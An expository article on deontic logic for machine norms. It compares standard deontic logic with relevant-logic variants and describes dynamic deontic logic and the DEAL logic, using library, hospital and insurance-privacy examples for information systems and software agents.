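# Deontic logic for machine norms under classical and relevant implication

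## Why information systems need a logic of obligation

Deontic logic studies obligation, permission and prohibition, and in particular what follows from statements about them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), someone has a duty to return a friend's car by noon, so not returning it by noon is impermissible. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright turned such inferences into a field of symbolic logic in 1951. McNamara, in the handbook chapter *Deontic Logic*, traces the name to a Greek term for what is binding and credits the English form to the philosopher C. D. Broad, who suggested it to von Wright. Deontic logic was first applied to ethics and law. Computer scientists took it up in the late 1980s because they had to describe systems whose users, and sometimes whose components, break the rules. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The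 Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, mention fault-tolerant software, electronic contracts, database constraints and legal expert systems.

What a list of norms requires depends on the logic applied to it, and most of all on the meaning of "if ... then". Those words have a stricter meaning in relevant logic than in classical logic, because the "if" part must have some bearing on the "then" part. Some ordinary rulebooks therefore have different implications under the two logics.

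### Hard and soft constraints

An information system stores data about some part of the world, called its universe of discourse, such as a company's employees in a personnel system. Designers also specify integrity constraints, which are properties the data must have. Meyer and colleagues give two examples for the personnel system: no employee holds a temporary and a permanent contract with the same employer at once, and nobody's age ever decreases. If the world obeys these constraints, they are called hard. A database state in which an employee grows younger can then only be a mistake, and the system may refuse it.

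Other properties should hold but do not always. For example, a salary should never fall, a bank balance should not drop below zero, and a borrower should return a library book within three weeks. Meyer and colleagues call these soft constraints, and cite *Specifying dynamic and deontic integrity constraints* (Wieringa, Meyer and Weigand, 1989) for the point that a specification needs them. A system that refused to record a pay cut would hold incorrect salary data, so it has to accept the new salary and also mark it as a breach.

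Wieringa, Weigand and colleagues (1991), in *The Inheritance of Dynamic and Deontic Integrity Constraints*, distinguish soft constraints from empirical limits, which look similar. A person's age must be at least zero because of what "age" means. An upper limit of 100 is an empirical claim, and some people will live longer. The requirement that a bank balance be at least zero is a norm. For empirical limits, Wieringa and colleagues suggest setting the bound so wide that no exception occurs during the useful life of the system. This does not work for norms, because a norm so wide that nobody ever breaks it no longer regulates anything.

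The library is the standard example. Meyer and colleagues write its main rule as

[borrow(p, b)] O(return(p, b) within 3 weeks)

where the square brackets mean "after this action" and O means "it is obligatory that". So once person p has borrowed book b, p ought to return it within three weeks. The library has no control over p, who may well keep the book. If so, a special proposition becomes true, a violation atom, whose whole content is that p has failed in this duty. A second rule then takes the violation atom as its condition: if p has failed to return b, p ought to pay a fine of $2. The new duty need not fall on the borrower, either. In a variant that Wieringa and Meyer, in *Actor-Oriented Specification of Dynamic and Deontic Integrity Constraints*, use, an unreturned book means that the library should send a reminder.

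Wieringa and colleagues work through the case with a 30-day limit and compare two ways of writing the rule. Under the "ought" version, a person who borrows a book must return it within 30 days, while under the "necessarily" version, the person necessarily does return it within 30 days. The "necessarily" version is false as a description of libraries, and using it as a database constraint makes the database inconsistent on day 31 if the book is still out. Under the "ought" version, the database stays consistent, and the designer can specify the consequences of the violation. When the borrower returns the book, the violation atom becomes false again, but the borrower still owes the $2.

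A database that stores only what is true can record that Ann kept a book for 40 days, but it doesn't follow from that fact that 40 days is too long or that she owes a fine. If the designer adds the time limit as one more truth about loans, Ann's 40 days contradict it, so the database cannot consistently record the breach. An "overdue" column solves the problem in a sense, and the violation atom amounts to such a column. But the column is useful only because one rule ties it to a missed duty and another ties it to a new duty, and both rules are about what ought to happen. Wieringa and colleagues describe their own method in similar terms. Their specification states, as a truth about every state of the database, that there is a norm, and then provides a way to detect and correct departures from it.

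### The logical vocabulary

A proposition is what a declarative sentence states, and it is either true or false: that Ann has returned the book, for instance. The letters A and B stand for propositions. Connectives build longer propositions from shorter ones: ¬A (not A), A ∧ B (A and B), A ∨ B (A or B or both). Classical logic treats "if A then B" as a connective too. Its name is material implication, its sign is ⊃, and a truth table fixes its meaning completely:

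| A | B | A ⊃ B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

A ⊃ B is false only when A is true and B is false. The last two rows, where A is false, give odd results. Suppose Ann returned her book on time. Then "if Ann's book is late, she ought to burn down the library" is true because its first half is false. Meyer and colleagues list this pattern among the deontic paradoxes and point out that it is already valid in propositional logic, without any theory of obligation. They recommend using the connectives in their formal sense and taking great care when translating between English rules and formulas. Relevant logicians would rather replace the connective itself.

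A logic consists of axioms and rules of inference. The best-known rule is modus ponens, which leads from A and A ⊃ B to B. A theorem is a formula that can be proved from the axioms and rules alone, such as A ⊃ A. A theory is a set of formulas that contains everything the logic lets one derive from its members. A norm set is a finite list of obligations, permissions and conditional norms, together with any facts they apply to. As written, a norm set is hardly ever a theory, but it generates one, which may differ from one logic to another.

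Deontic logic represents obligation with a modal operator, O. A modal operator, such as "necessarily", attaches to a proposition and forms a new one whose truth does not depend only on whether the original is true. O behaves much like "necessarily", except that what is obligatory may not happen. Permission can be defined in terms of O. PA, "it is permitted that A", is defined as ¬O¬A, which means that there is no obligation that A be false.

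Logicians usually explain these operators using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. One world is acceptable from another if everything obligatory in the second happens in the first. OA is true at a world if A is true at every world acceptable from it, and PA is true if A is true at one or more of them. The standard system of deontic logic also assumes that at least one world is acceptable from any given world. On this account, "the book is late" and "the book ought to be back" are both true of Ann's book, because it is late in the actual world but back on time in every acceptable world.

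A theory is *inconsistent* if it contains both A and ¬A for some proposition A, and *trivial* if it contains every formula of the language. In classical logic, every inconsistent theory is trivial. Suppose a theory contains A and ¬A, and let B be any proposition. By the truth table for ⊃, A ⊃ B is true whenever ¬A is true, so the theory contains A ⊃ B. It also contains A, so by modus ponens it contains B. If one clerk records that Ann has returned her book and another records that she has not, it follows classically that Bob owes $2, even if he has never used the library. Logicians call this principle *ex falso quodlibet*, "from a falsehood, anything". Logics that reject it, including the relevant logics, are called paraconsistent. In such a logic, a theory can contain a contradiction about Ann without containing the claim that Bob owes $2.

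### Consequences that nobody wrote down

According to Meyer and colleagues, one reason to write a specification in logic is that designers can derive further properties from it and check whether they hold in the world. These properties are often surprising. Wieringa and colleagues borrow a university enrolment example from earlier database research. A student can enrol in a course if it is not full, but an undergraduate who wants to take a graduate course must also have permission. John is an undergraduate without permission, and the graduate course he wants has places left. Because John is a student and a graduate course is a course, the general rule allows him to enrol.

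The designers plainly meant the opposite. According to Wieringa and colleagues, they got the direction of the "if" wrong. Their general rule makes free places sufficient for enrolment, so when a course has free places, no further requirement can matter. The rule should say that if a student enrols, then the course is not full, which makes free places necessary. When the permission rule takes the same form, a student must meet both conditions to enrol. Wieringa and colleagues think people make this mistake partly because they read an order in time into the implication sign, as though whatever comes before the arrow had to happen first.

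The parking example shows how two sensible rules about who may park can together imply a strange claim about the lots themselves. Managers may park in any lot that is not full. Holders of a parking licence may park in a lot only if it is numbered. If a manager also holds a licence, she may park in any lot that is not full, and any lot where she may park is numbered. It follows that every lot that is not full is numbered.

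Few logics forbid chaining two conditionals, so changing the logic would not remove this result. But the logic does affect what follows if the company has one empty lot without a number. The theory then contains both the proposition that the lot is numbered and its negation. In classical logic this makes the theory trivial, so it implies both that every employee may park everywhere and that no employee may park anywhere. In a paraconsistent logic, the effects of the contradiction can be confined to that lot. Neither logic corrects the rules. Wieringa and colleagues go on to improve the specification, which is the right response once somebody has noticed the fault, but the choice of logic matters most before then.

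Rules about what to do after a breach raise a different difficulty. Consider a software agent that looks after patient records in a hospital, under these norms and with this fact:

1. The agent ought to keep the record confidential.
2. It ought to be that, if the agent keeps the record confidential, it sends no breach notice.
3. If the agent does not keep the record confidential, it ought to send a breach notice.
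4. The record has leaked.

Nobody at the hospital would find this confusing. The agent has failed in its main duty and should now send the notice. The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Meyer and colleagues give a close parallel from systems design: there should be no error; if there is an error, there should be a warning; if there is no error, there should be no warning; there is an error. They report that standard deontic logic cannot represent such a set without producing a contradiction or making one of the sentences redundant. That is a serious failing in a specification language, because the library's fine and almost any penalty clause have the same structure. In the English wording of the hospital norms, the "ought" governs the whole conditional in sentence 2 but only its second half in sentence 3, and the formal analysis depends on that difference.

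### Whether norms can have a logic at all

Jørgensen's dilemma is an older worry about whether deontic logic is possible. Logic studies what follows from what, and on the usual account a conclusion follows if it must be true whenever the premises are true. Many philosophers have held that norms are neither true nor false. "Keep the record confidential" may be wise or unfair, but it is hard to see what would make it false. If these philosophers are right, nothing can follow from a norm and deontic logic has no subject, yet some norms do seem to follow from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the puzzle to Jørgen Jørgensen, who published it in 1937.

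The usual reply distinguishes a norm from a normative proposition. An official who tells a driver "You may park here for one hour" may be granting permission, in which case the words create a norm. A passer-by can use the same words to report what the town's regulations already allow, and can be mistaken. On this view, deontic logic deals with normative propositions, such as the passer-by's statement. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, call this the mainstream approach and mention a rival, the logic of imperatives, which works with the commands themselves. Some philosophers doubt that the two uses exclude each other, because an official with the right authority may grant the permission and, by the same act, make it true that the driver has it.

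The mainstream reply fits information systems well. The hospital's board issues the rule on confidentiality, and the specification records that there is such a rule. That record is true or false like any other entry. But a careless board can require a breach notice in one paragraph of its rulebook and forbid it in another. "The rules require a notice" and "the rules forbid a notice" are then both true as reports of the rulebook. Anyone who reads O as "the rules require that" therefore needs a separate argument for any principle that rules out conflicting obligations, and the standard system has such a principle as an axiom.

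## Standard deontic logic, the classical system

Standard deontic logic (SDL) consists of classical propositional logic, the operator O and a few principles about O. Modal logicians call it KD after its two modal axioms, the second of which, D, rules out conflicting obligations. Despite the name "standard", Hilpinen and McNamara (2013), in *Deontic Logic: A Historical Survey and Introduction*, think most researchers would deny that all of SDL's theorems are logical truths. It is still the best-known system, and logicians compare other systems with it.

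### Axioms and rules

The language has propositional variables (p, q and so on), the classical connectives, and O. Putting O in front of any formula makes another formula, so the language includes mixed formulas such as ¬p ⊃ Oq ("if Ann does not return the book, she ought to pay $2") and nested ones such as O(Op ⊃ p).

The axioms are all the tautologies of classical logic, which are the formulas that come out true on every row of a truth table, plus every formula of these two forms:

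K: O(A ⊃ B) ⊃ (OA ⊃ OB)

D: OA ⊃ ¬O¬A

Suppose Ann ought to return her book, and it ought to be that if she returns it, she returns it undamaged. By K, she ought to return it undamaged. By D, she then has no obligation to fail to do so.

SDL has two rules, modus ponens (also called detachment) and necessitation. Necessitation leads from A to OA, but only if A is a theorem. "Ann's book is late" is true but not a theorem, so it does not follow by necessitation that the book ought to be late.

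Two further principles follow. Inheritance is the rule that if A ⊃ B is a theorem, so is OA ⊃ OB. Its proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose A ⊃ B is a theorem.
2. By necessitation, O(A ⊃ B) is a theorem.
3. By K and modus ponens, OA ⊃ OB is a theorem.

Aggregation is the principle that OA and OB together imply O(A ∧ B):

1. A ⊃ (B ⊃ (A ∧ B)) is a tautology.
2. By inheritance, OA ⊃ O(B ⊃ (A ∧ B)).
3. By K, O(B ⊃ (A ∧ B)) ⊃ (OB ⊃ O(A ∧ B)).
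4. Chaining these gives OA ⊃ (OB ⊃ O(A ∧ B)), which is classically equivalent to (OA ∧ OB) ⊃ O(A ∧ B).

Neither proof uses D. Inheritance also gives the converse of aggregation, because A ∧ B implies A and implies B. So in SDL, ten separate obligations are equivalent to one obligation to do all ten things.

The first step in the proof of aggregation depends on material implication, because the tautology it uses holds even when A has no bearing on B. That formula is no longer a theorem when relevant implication (→) replaces ⊃. In *Relevant Deontic Logic Reconsidered*, Standefer (2026) therefore takes aggregation and inheritance as basic principles, and his minimal relevant systems have both without K.

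### Permission and prohibition

SDL defines its other deontic notions in terms of O. A is forbidden if O¬A, and PA ("A is permitted") is short for ¬O¬A. D is therefore equivalent to OA ⊃ PA, which means that whatever is obligatory is permitted. Every proposition is obligatory, forbidden or optional, where "optional" means that both it and its negation are permitted. Classical logic and the definitions are enough to guarantee that at least one of these labels applies, but D is needed to guarantee that only one does.

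The definition of permission is open to dispute. In the Stanford Encyclopedia entry (revised in 2021), McNamara and Van De Putte give the example of a legal system that has not yet decided whether a website may store people's search data. SDL has no separate label for undecided matters. A norm set that never mentions A normally implies that A is either forbidden or permitted, but not which, so silence does not amount to permission. McNamara and Van De Putte show that a further operator, "according to the normative system", can express the gap.

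The advice "Although you can skip the meeting, you ought to attend" is sensible English, but its obvious translation, P¬A ∧ OA, is a contradiction in SDL because P¬A is equivalent to ¬OA. If P stands for permission, O has to mean "must". A specification that distinguishes requirements from recommendations therefore needs another operator for the recommendations.

### Ideal worlds

Formally, a possible-worlds model of SDL has a set of worlds and specifies which propositions are true at each. It also assigns every world a non-empty set of ideal worlds, the ones acceptable from it. OA is true at a world if and only if A is true at all of its ideal worlds, and PA is true if and only if A is true at one or more of them. A formula is valid if it is true at every world in every such model, and the valid formulas are exactly the theorems of SDL.

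Here is a model with three worlds. Let r be "Ann returns her book on time" and b "Ann borrows another book".

| World | r | b | Ideal worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | false | false | u, v |
| u | true | true | u, v |
| v | true | false | u, v |

The actual world is w, where Ann's book is late. The formula Or is true at w because r is true at both u and v. Ann has not done her duty at w, since r is false there, and the model represents this breach without contradiction. Ob is false at w because b is false at v, and O¬b is false because b is true at u, so borrowing another book is optional. O(r ∨ b) is true and O(r ∧ b) is false. O(b ∨ ¬b) is true, as it is in every model.

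The formula b ⊃ O¬r, "if Ann borrows another book, she ought to return the first one late", is also true at w. It is true only because b is false at w, since ¬r is true in no ideal world.

The apparent truism O(OA ⊃ A), roughly "it ought to be that obligations are fulfilled", is not a theorem of SDL. A small change to the model shows this. Suppose v is the only ideal world for u, and the rest of the model stays the same. Then O¬b is true at u, although b is true there too. So O¬b ⊃ ¬b is false at u, and because u is ideal for w, O(O¬b ⊃ ¬b) is false at w. McNamara and Van De Putte explain that requiring every ideal world to be ideal for itself makes the formula valid.

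Axiom D corresponds to the requirement that every world have at least one ideal world. If OA and O¬A were both true at a world that has an ideal world, A and ¬A would both be true at that ideal world, which is impossible. So OA rules out O¬A, as D requires. If a world has no ideal worlds, every proposition is true in all of them, because there are none in which it could be false. OA and O¬A are then both true, and D fails.

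The first half of this argument also assumes that no world makes both A and ¬A true. In the models Standefer uses for relevant logics, points take the place of worlds, and some points can make both true. Giving each point an ideal point is then not enough to make D valid, so he imposes a stronger condition.

### Consistent obligations and consistent norm sets

People can issue conflicting norms despite axiom D. If a norm set records both of the hospital board's clashing rules on breach notices as obligations, it is inconsistent in SDL and therefore trivial. A designer who notices this knows that the rulebook contains a fault but cannot use the theory to find it. Dropping D would not solve the problem, since K and necessitation are enough to make everything obligatory once two obligations contradict each other.

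SDL also does not detect some conflicts between obligations. If an agent ought to be at two meetings held at the same time in different cities, SDL yields no contradiction, because the two obligations are logically compatible. It combines them into an obligation to attend both. McNamara and Van De Putte point out that the contradiction appears only when one adds a possibility operator, the fact that nobody can attend both, and the principle that what is obligatory is possible.

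Von Wright's 1951 paper *Deontic Logic* has a counterpart of D called the Principle of Permission, which states that any act is permitted or its negation is. He argues from ordinary language, in which he thinks we would not accept as true that one act is both obligatory and forbidden, although he allows that one moral code may require what another forbids. The argument is plausible if O means what someone ought to do all things considered, but much weaker if O means what a rulebook like the hospital's requires.

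Three claims about consistency are equivalent in SDL:

| Name | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom D | OA ⊃ ¬O¬A | What is obligatory is permitted |
| No conflicts | ¬(OA ∧ O¬A) | No two obligations contradict each other |
| No contradictory duty | ¬O(A ∧ ¬A) | No single obligation is self-contradictory |

D and "no conflicts" are equivalent by the truth tables for ⊃, ∧ and ¬. "No conflicts" and "no contradictory duty" are equivalent because aggregation turns OA ∧ O¬A into O(A ∧ ¬A), and inheritance turns it back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* treats this second equivalence as a puzzle for SDL. A person who promises one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to meet him seems to have two conflicting duties. It doesn't follow that he has a single duty to both meet Jones and not meet him, since neither friend asked for that. Separating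 the two claims is routine in logics that allow for conflicts, and a logic without aggregation can do so.

A relevant base separates them in another way. Standefer starts from R, a strong relevant logic, adds K, aggregation, inheritance and D (with → for ⊃), and derives the other two claims:

1. O¬A ∨ ¬O¬A is an instance of the law of excluded middle, "B or not B", which is a theorem of R.
2. By D, replace O¬A with ¬OA. The result is ¬OA ∨ ¬O¬A.
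3. This is equivalent to ¬(OA ∧ O¬A), "no conflicts".
4. By inheritance, O(A ∧ ¬A) → (OA ∧ O¬A). Since the second half is false by step 3, so is the first: ¬O(A ∧ ¬A).

The relevant logic RW, which is R without the axiom (A → (A → B)) → (A → B), does not have excluded middle as a theorem, so the derivation fails at step 1. Standefer reports that "no contradictory duty" is not a theorem over RW even though D is an axiom. "No conflicts" can't be a theorem either, because step 4 still works in RW. All three claims hold over R, but a theory over R can contain both OA and O¬A without being trivial, because R is paraconsistent.

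### Are logical truths obligatory?

In SDL, necessitation makes it obligatory that Ann either returns her book or does not. Von Wright's 1951 system has no necessitation rule. Its letters name kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, and its basic operator is P, for permission. Besides the Principle of Permission, von Wright assumes that "A or B" is permitted exactly when A is permitted or B is. Since O applies only to names of acts and OA is a sentence, neither OOA nor the mixed formula A ⊃ OA is well formed. The system also cannot express a violation, OA ∧ ¬A. According to Hilpinen and McNamara, later logicians moved from this system to SDL by applying O and P to propositions and adding necessitation.

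Von Wright's Principle of Deontic Contingency leaves open whether a tautologous act is obligatory. A tautology is necessarily true, but nobody need know that it is true, and von Wright asked whether obligation is like necessity or like knowledge in this respect. He found it perhaps "awkward" to permit a contradictory act but could think of no logical argument against doing so. Pascucci (2017), in *Anderson's Restriction of Deontic Modalities to Contingent Propositions*, discusses a more radical solution, which applies "obligatory" only to propositions that could be either true or false.

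McNamara and Van De Putte also object that in SDL something is always obligatory, although it seems possible that nothing was obligatory when no rational agents existed. Standefer quotes a joke by the logician Nuel Belnap and his co-authors that we may be relieved to have no obligation to see to it that 2 + 2 = 4.

The main argument for necessitation is that it does little harm, since nobody can violate a duty to make a tautology true. The rule also places SDL among the normal modal logics, whose mathematics is well understood. The objection to it depends partly on the reading of O. "It ought to be that contradictions are false" is odd but hardly objectionable, although it has little to do with anyone's duties. Hilpinen and McNamara also show that von Wright gained little by leaving the rule out, because in his system every tautology is obligatory if anything is. Necessitation therefore excludes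 only empty normative systems, in which everything is permitted and nothing is obligatory.

That argument is strong on a classical base, because B ⊃ (A ∨ ¬A) is a theorem for any B. Given inheritance, one real duty makes every tautology obligatory, and a norm set for a working machine will contain at least one such duty. Avoiding these empty duties requires restricting inheritance or changing the implication. In a logic with variable sharing, A → B is a theorem only if A and B share a propositional variable. A duty to return a book then does not imply a duty that it rain or not rain, so dropping necessitation, as Standefer's minimal systems do, makes a real difference. Ordinary possible-worlds models validate necessitation, because a theorem is true in every world and hence in every ideal one.

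### Where the known troubles come from

Some of SDL's problems arise from more than one principle. For instance, deontic explosion, in which two contradictory obligations make everything obligatory, depends on aggregation, inheritance and the classical principle that a contradiction implies anything. The table lists each problem under the principle most closely tied to it.

| Principle | Troubles |
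|---|---|
| Material implication | Conditional norms that are true only because their condition is false; the paradox of commitment |
| Inheritance | Ross's paradox; the Good Samaritan; the paradox of epistemic obligation |
| Aggregation | The collapse of conflicting duties into one impossible duty; deontic explosion |
| Detachment of conditional norms | Chisholm's set, which has the same form as the hospital's four sentences; the gentle murder paradox |

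## Writing moral norms for information systems and software agents

Standard deontic logic attaches the obligation operator O to a whole proposition. If A is "John's medical record stays confidential", OA is the same formula whether the duty falls on the hospital, on John's physician or on the program that manages the files, whatever these parties know, and whatever action would keep the record confidential. People who read hospital rules fill in such details without noticing, but a program can't, so logicians express these details with additional operators for agency, knowledge and belief, and named actions.

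### Who has to act

The agency operator is called stit, short for "sees to it that", and the formula [a stit: A] means that agent a sees to it that A. If A is "the light is on", the formula means that a switches the light on. *Deontic logic and computer-supported computer ethics* (Van den Hoven and Lokhorst, 2002) takes the operator from a 2001 book by Belnap, Perloff and Xu, who hold that norms are usually about what someone does and so have the form O[a stit: A].

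With stit, negation can go outside or inside the stit operator. Let A be "John's employer knows his diagnosis". O¬[a stit: A] means that a ought not to bring it about that the employer knows, while O[a stit: ¬A] means that a ought to prevent the employer from knowing. A clerk who keeps quiet while a colleague leaks the file complies with O¬[a stit: A] but violates O[a stit: ¬A]. Without stit, both duties would be written as O¬A.

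Van den Hoven and Lokhorst call the stit ("sees to it that") operator "antinormal". A normal operator such as O applies to every theorem, but nobody sees to it that a theorem is true, since it would be true anyway. So if every duty has the form O[a stit: A], no one has the empty duties that necessitation creates.

A postulate about several agents is more awkward. If a and b are different agents, a cannot see to it that b sees to it that A. As van den Hoven and Lokhorst put it, if a wants A to be the case, a has to take care of it personally. In combination with SDL, this has a consequence for delegation:

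1. ¬[a stit: [b stit: A]] is a theorem.
2. By necessitation, O¬[a stit: [b stit: A]].
3. By axiom D, ¬O[a stit: [b stit: A]].

A manager then cannot have a duty to see to it that a clerk encrypts a file. A specification has to express delegation differently, for instance as a duty to see to it that the clerk has a duty to encrypt the file: O[a stit: O[b stit: A]].

### What the agents know

Kₐ A means that agent a knows that A, and Bₐ A means that a believes that A. The subscript distinguishes this B from the letter for a proposition. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst treat both operators as basic because neither can be defined in terms of the other. Knowledge, unlike belief, implies truth, so Kₐ A ⊃ A is a theorem of standard epistemic logic, the logic of these operators.

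Norms can involve knowledge in two ways. A confidentiality rule limits what other people may learn. A duty may also depend on what its bearer knows, since a physician who does not know that John is ill can hardly be obliged to tell him. Van Eijck and Ju (2016), in *Modelling Legal Relations*, call this "knowledge based obligation" and model it in dynamic logic, which computer scientists developed for reasoning about programs.

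### Which action

Stit identifies what an agent does by its result. Programmers often work the other way round: they name an action, such as borrowing or returning a book, and then specify its results. Dynamic logic works like this too. [α]A means that A holds after every performance of the action α, and the library's rule about returning books began with an operator of this sort. In *A different approach to deontic logic* (1988), the Dutch computer scientist John-Jules Meyer turned dynamic logic into a deontic logic. He borrowed a constant V, "there is a violation", from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, and used it to define prohibition (F), permission and obligation for actions:

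| Formula | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Fα | [α]V | Every way of performing α leads to a violation |
| Pα | ¬Fα | At least one way of performing α leads to no violation |
| Oα | F(−α) | Every way of not performing α leads to a violation |

The worlds in a model are now the states of a system, and each action connects a state with the states it can lead to. The action −α, "not α", is harder to define. Meyer preferred to distinguish actions by name, so that a different action can be a case of −α even if it has the same effect as α. The alternative is to count every change of state that α cannot produce as a case of −α. But if buying the library an identical copy leaves it in the same state as returning the borrowed one, Ann would then count as having returned her book when she bought a new one.

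The logic also has compound actions. The action α ; β is α followed by β, α ∪ β is a choice between them, and α & β is both at once. Suppose a hospital's agent ought to encrypt a record (α) and then send it (β). This duty breaks down into two:

1. O(α ; β) is short for [−(α ; β)]V.
2. An agent fails to do α and then β either by not doing α, or by doing α and then not doing β. So step 1 is equivalent to [−α]V ∧ [α][−β]V.
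3. By the definition of O, this is Oα ∧ [α]Oβ.

So the agent ought to encrypt the record, and once it has done so, it ought to send it. This is the expected result, but prohibition works less well. F(α ; β) is equivalent to [α]Fβ, so a sequence is forbidden exactly when its last step is forbidden after the earlier ones. Suppose the agent copies John's record without consent, deletes the copy, and ends up in a state without a violation. The whole sequence is then permitted, even though the copying was forbidden. A designer who wants the system to keep a record of the breach has to make V persist. Meyer (2019), in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, reviews later systems that handle violations more expressively, some of which classify transitions as well as states as red or green.

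Meyer's definition of F, on which an action is forbidden if every performance of it leads to a violation, also causes trouble. *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* compares it with a definition on which an action is forbidden if at least one performance leads to a violation, and concludes that both yield implausible theorems. If the violation is an outsider reading John's record, Meyer's definition permits the agent to send the record by ordinary e-mail, as long as the message might go unread on the way. On the alternative definition, α is permitted only if every performance avoids a violation. Whatever holds after every performance of α also holds after every performance of α & β, so an agent that may open John's record may also open it while showing the screen to his employer.

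The system does have an advantage for anyone who works with real rulebooks, because it can represent conflicting rules. Meyer and colleagues note that neither ¬(Oα ∧ O−α) nor Oα ⊃ Pα is valid in it. When the hospital board both requires and forbids a breach notice, a specification can record both rules without contradiction, and the agent will be in violation whatever it does. However, the system's formulas describe only what would hold if someone performed an action, not whether anyone has performed it, so a record of what users did has to come from elsewhere.

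### The logic DEAL

Van den Hoven and Lokhorst wanted a formal language for computer ethics, the field that has dealt since the early 1980s with the moral problems of computing. They point out that its questions seem to have little in common: software patents, genetic privacy, identity theft, the choice of new internet domain names. The moral language people use about them, however, has a common structure, which they illustrate with four norms:

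- *Intellectual property.* If John has a right in a piece of information, Peter ought to have John's permission to acquire, process or disseminate it.
- *Privacy.* If the information is about John, Peter may not acquire it without John's consent, and if he already has it, he may not process or disseminate it without that consent.
- *Equal access.* If one person is informed about something, all ought to be informed about it.
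- *The duty to inform.* If John has an information responsibility for something, he must see to it that specific others have access to it.

The rules on property and privacy are almost the same. John has a say under the first because he is the owner, and under the second because the information is about him. The equal-access rule, written with knowledge operators but no stit, reads "if one person knows, it ought to be that everyone knows". It names no agent, so no one in particular has to act. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst mention governments as a candidate for that agent. They also have in mind only information that is especially important to people. Without that restriction, the rule would require the publication of John's diagnosis as soon as his physician knew it.

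Their logic, DEAL (deontic epistemic action logic), combines the O of SDL, the K and B of standard epistemic logic, and the stit operator of Belnap, Perloff and Xu. Together these operators can express many norms about information. In the table, A is "John has diabetes", j is John, and h is his physician, Helen. Each formula is one possible translation of a kind of norm that van den Hoven and Lokhorst mention.

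| Norm | Formula |
|---|---|
| John may find out | P[j stit: Kⱼ A] |
| Helen must see to it that John knows | O[h stit: Kⱼ A] |
| Helen may let John know | P[h stit: Kⱼ A] |
| Helen must keep John from believing a falsehood | ¬A ⊃ O[h stit: ¬Bⱼ A] |
| John may remain ignorant | P¬Kⱼ A |

Writing the norms this way shows how vague the word "right" is. If John's right to know is only the permission on the first line, the hospital needn't help him. If it is a claim on Helen, the second line is the right formula. A right to remain ignorant is vague in the same way. The permission P¬Kⱼ A does not forbid Helen from telling him, whereas O¬[h stit: Kⱼ A] does.

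Van den Hoven and Lokhorst leave open how DEAL's operators interact. Belnap, Perloff and Xu had worked out a joint logic of O and stit, but they only hinted at combining stit with knowledge and did not consider all three together. DEAL is therefore closer to a common notation than to a finished logical system.

### Two norms in symbols

The privacy norm has a part about acquiring information. Let p be Peter, and let C be "John has consented":

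(¬Kₚ A ∧ ¬C) ⊃ ¬P[p stit: Kₚ A]

The first half, before ⊃ ("if ... then"), reads: it is not the case (¬) that Peter knows (Kₚ) that John has diabetes (A), and (∧) John has not consented (¬C). The second half reads: it is not permitted (¬P) that Peter sees to it (p stit) that Peter knows (Kₚ) that John has diabetes (A). In plain English, Peter may not find out without John's consent. For disseminating, take another person, Mary (m):

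(Kₚ A ∧ ¬C) ⊃ ¬P[p stit: Kₘ A]

If Peter knows and John has not consented, Peter may not see to it that Mary knows. The ban on processing needs a further proposition, such as "Peter has run John's record through a risk model", because Peter can process the record without changing what anyone knows.

Neither formula makes it permissible to pass on the information once John has consented. If C is true, the antecedent of each conditional is false, and nothing follows about what Peter may do. A designer who wants consent to make this permissible has to add another norm that says so.

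The duty to inform can be written for Helen as

Kₕ A ⊃ O[h stit: Kⱼ A]

If (⊃) Helen knows (Kₕ) that John has diabetes (A), then it is obligatory (O) that Helen sees to it (h stit) that John knows (Kⱼ) that he has diabetes (A). The condition Kₕ A limits the duty to what Helen knows, but it does not prevent the paradox of epistemic obligation. John can only know that he has diabetes if he has it, so by inheritance, a duty that he know it implies a duty that he have it.

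### From theorem provers to insurance agents

Van den Hoven and Lokhorst proposed automating moral reasoning with modal theorem provers, which are programs that search for a proof that one formula follows from others. They argued that a moral question about two people may be trivial, but that an organisation with hundreds of employees and thousands of clients, all with their own duties and sources of information, is too complicated for anyone to work through by hand. A hospital, for example, could enter its rules and check whether a certain clerk may forward a certain file.

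They compare the prospects with those of predicate logic, which also lacks a complete mechanical method, though the programming language Prolog handles enough of it for practical purposes. They also admit that the modal provers of their day were very hard to use and ran on only one or two versions of Unix.

The agents that followed did not use a theorem prover. Wiegel, Van den Hoven and Lokhorst (2005), in *Privacy, Deontic Epistemic Action Logic and Software Agents*, describe a system for protecting medical information, and the paper also appears, slightly revised, as a chapter of Vincent Wiegel's 2007 thesis. They wrote the norms in DEAL and then translated them by hand into JACK, a programming environment for software agents. A JACK agent has beliefs, desires and intentions, after a model by the philosopher Michael Bratman. As Wiegel, in *SophoLab*, describes it, the translation went roughly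 like this:

| DEAL | JACK |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and belief | A table of stored facts, with no distinction between the two |
| Stit | A plan, whose steps change the stored facts or send messages |
| Obligation | A plan that starts when a certain event occurs and two conditions hold |

A request for information or a change in the data can start such a plan. For example, if a patient's blood sugar rises above a threshold and the plan's conditions hold, the change triggers the plan for informing the patient. Every piece of data also has a label for its sphere, an idea from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. What John tells his physician belongs to the medical sphere, and his insurer may not use it without his explicit consent. The most unusual design choice was to make the information itself an agent that gives access to people with a right to the data and informs those it must inform.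 Wiegel justifies this by arguing that a human owner has other interests and may forget.

The test case was an application for life insurance. The applicant fills in personal details, a product request and a medical questionnaire, and sends the medical part separately. An administrative employee handles the application, while a medical underwriter assesses the health data and consults the insurer's own physician if necessary. If something is unclear, the applicant may allow their attending physician to answer questions, but only about the sections listed in the consent. A matrix assigned rights and duties to these five roles. For instance, the medical underwriter may use the health data but not decide on the application, while the administrative employee may decide but not use the health data. Wiegel's examples of what can go wrong include an insurer who asks about matters outside the consent,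 an employee who sells data to a pharmaceutical firm, and an applicant who puts the medical form in the wrong envelope.

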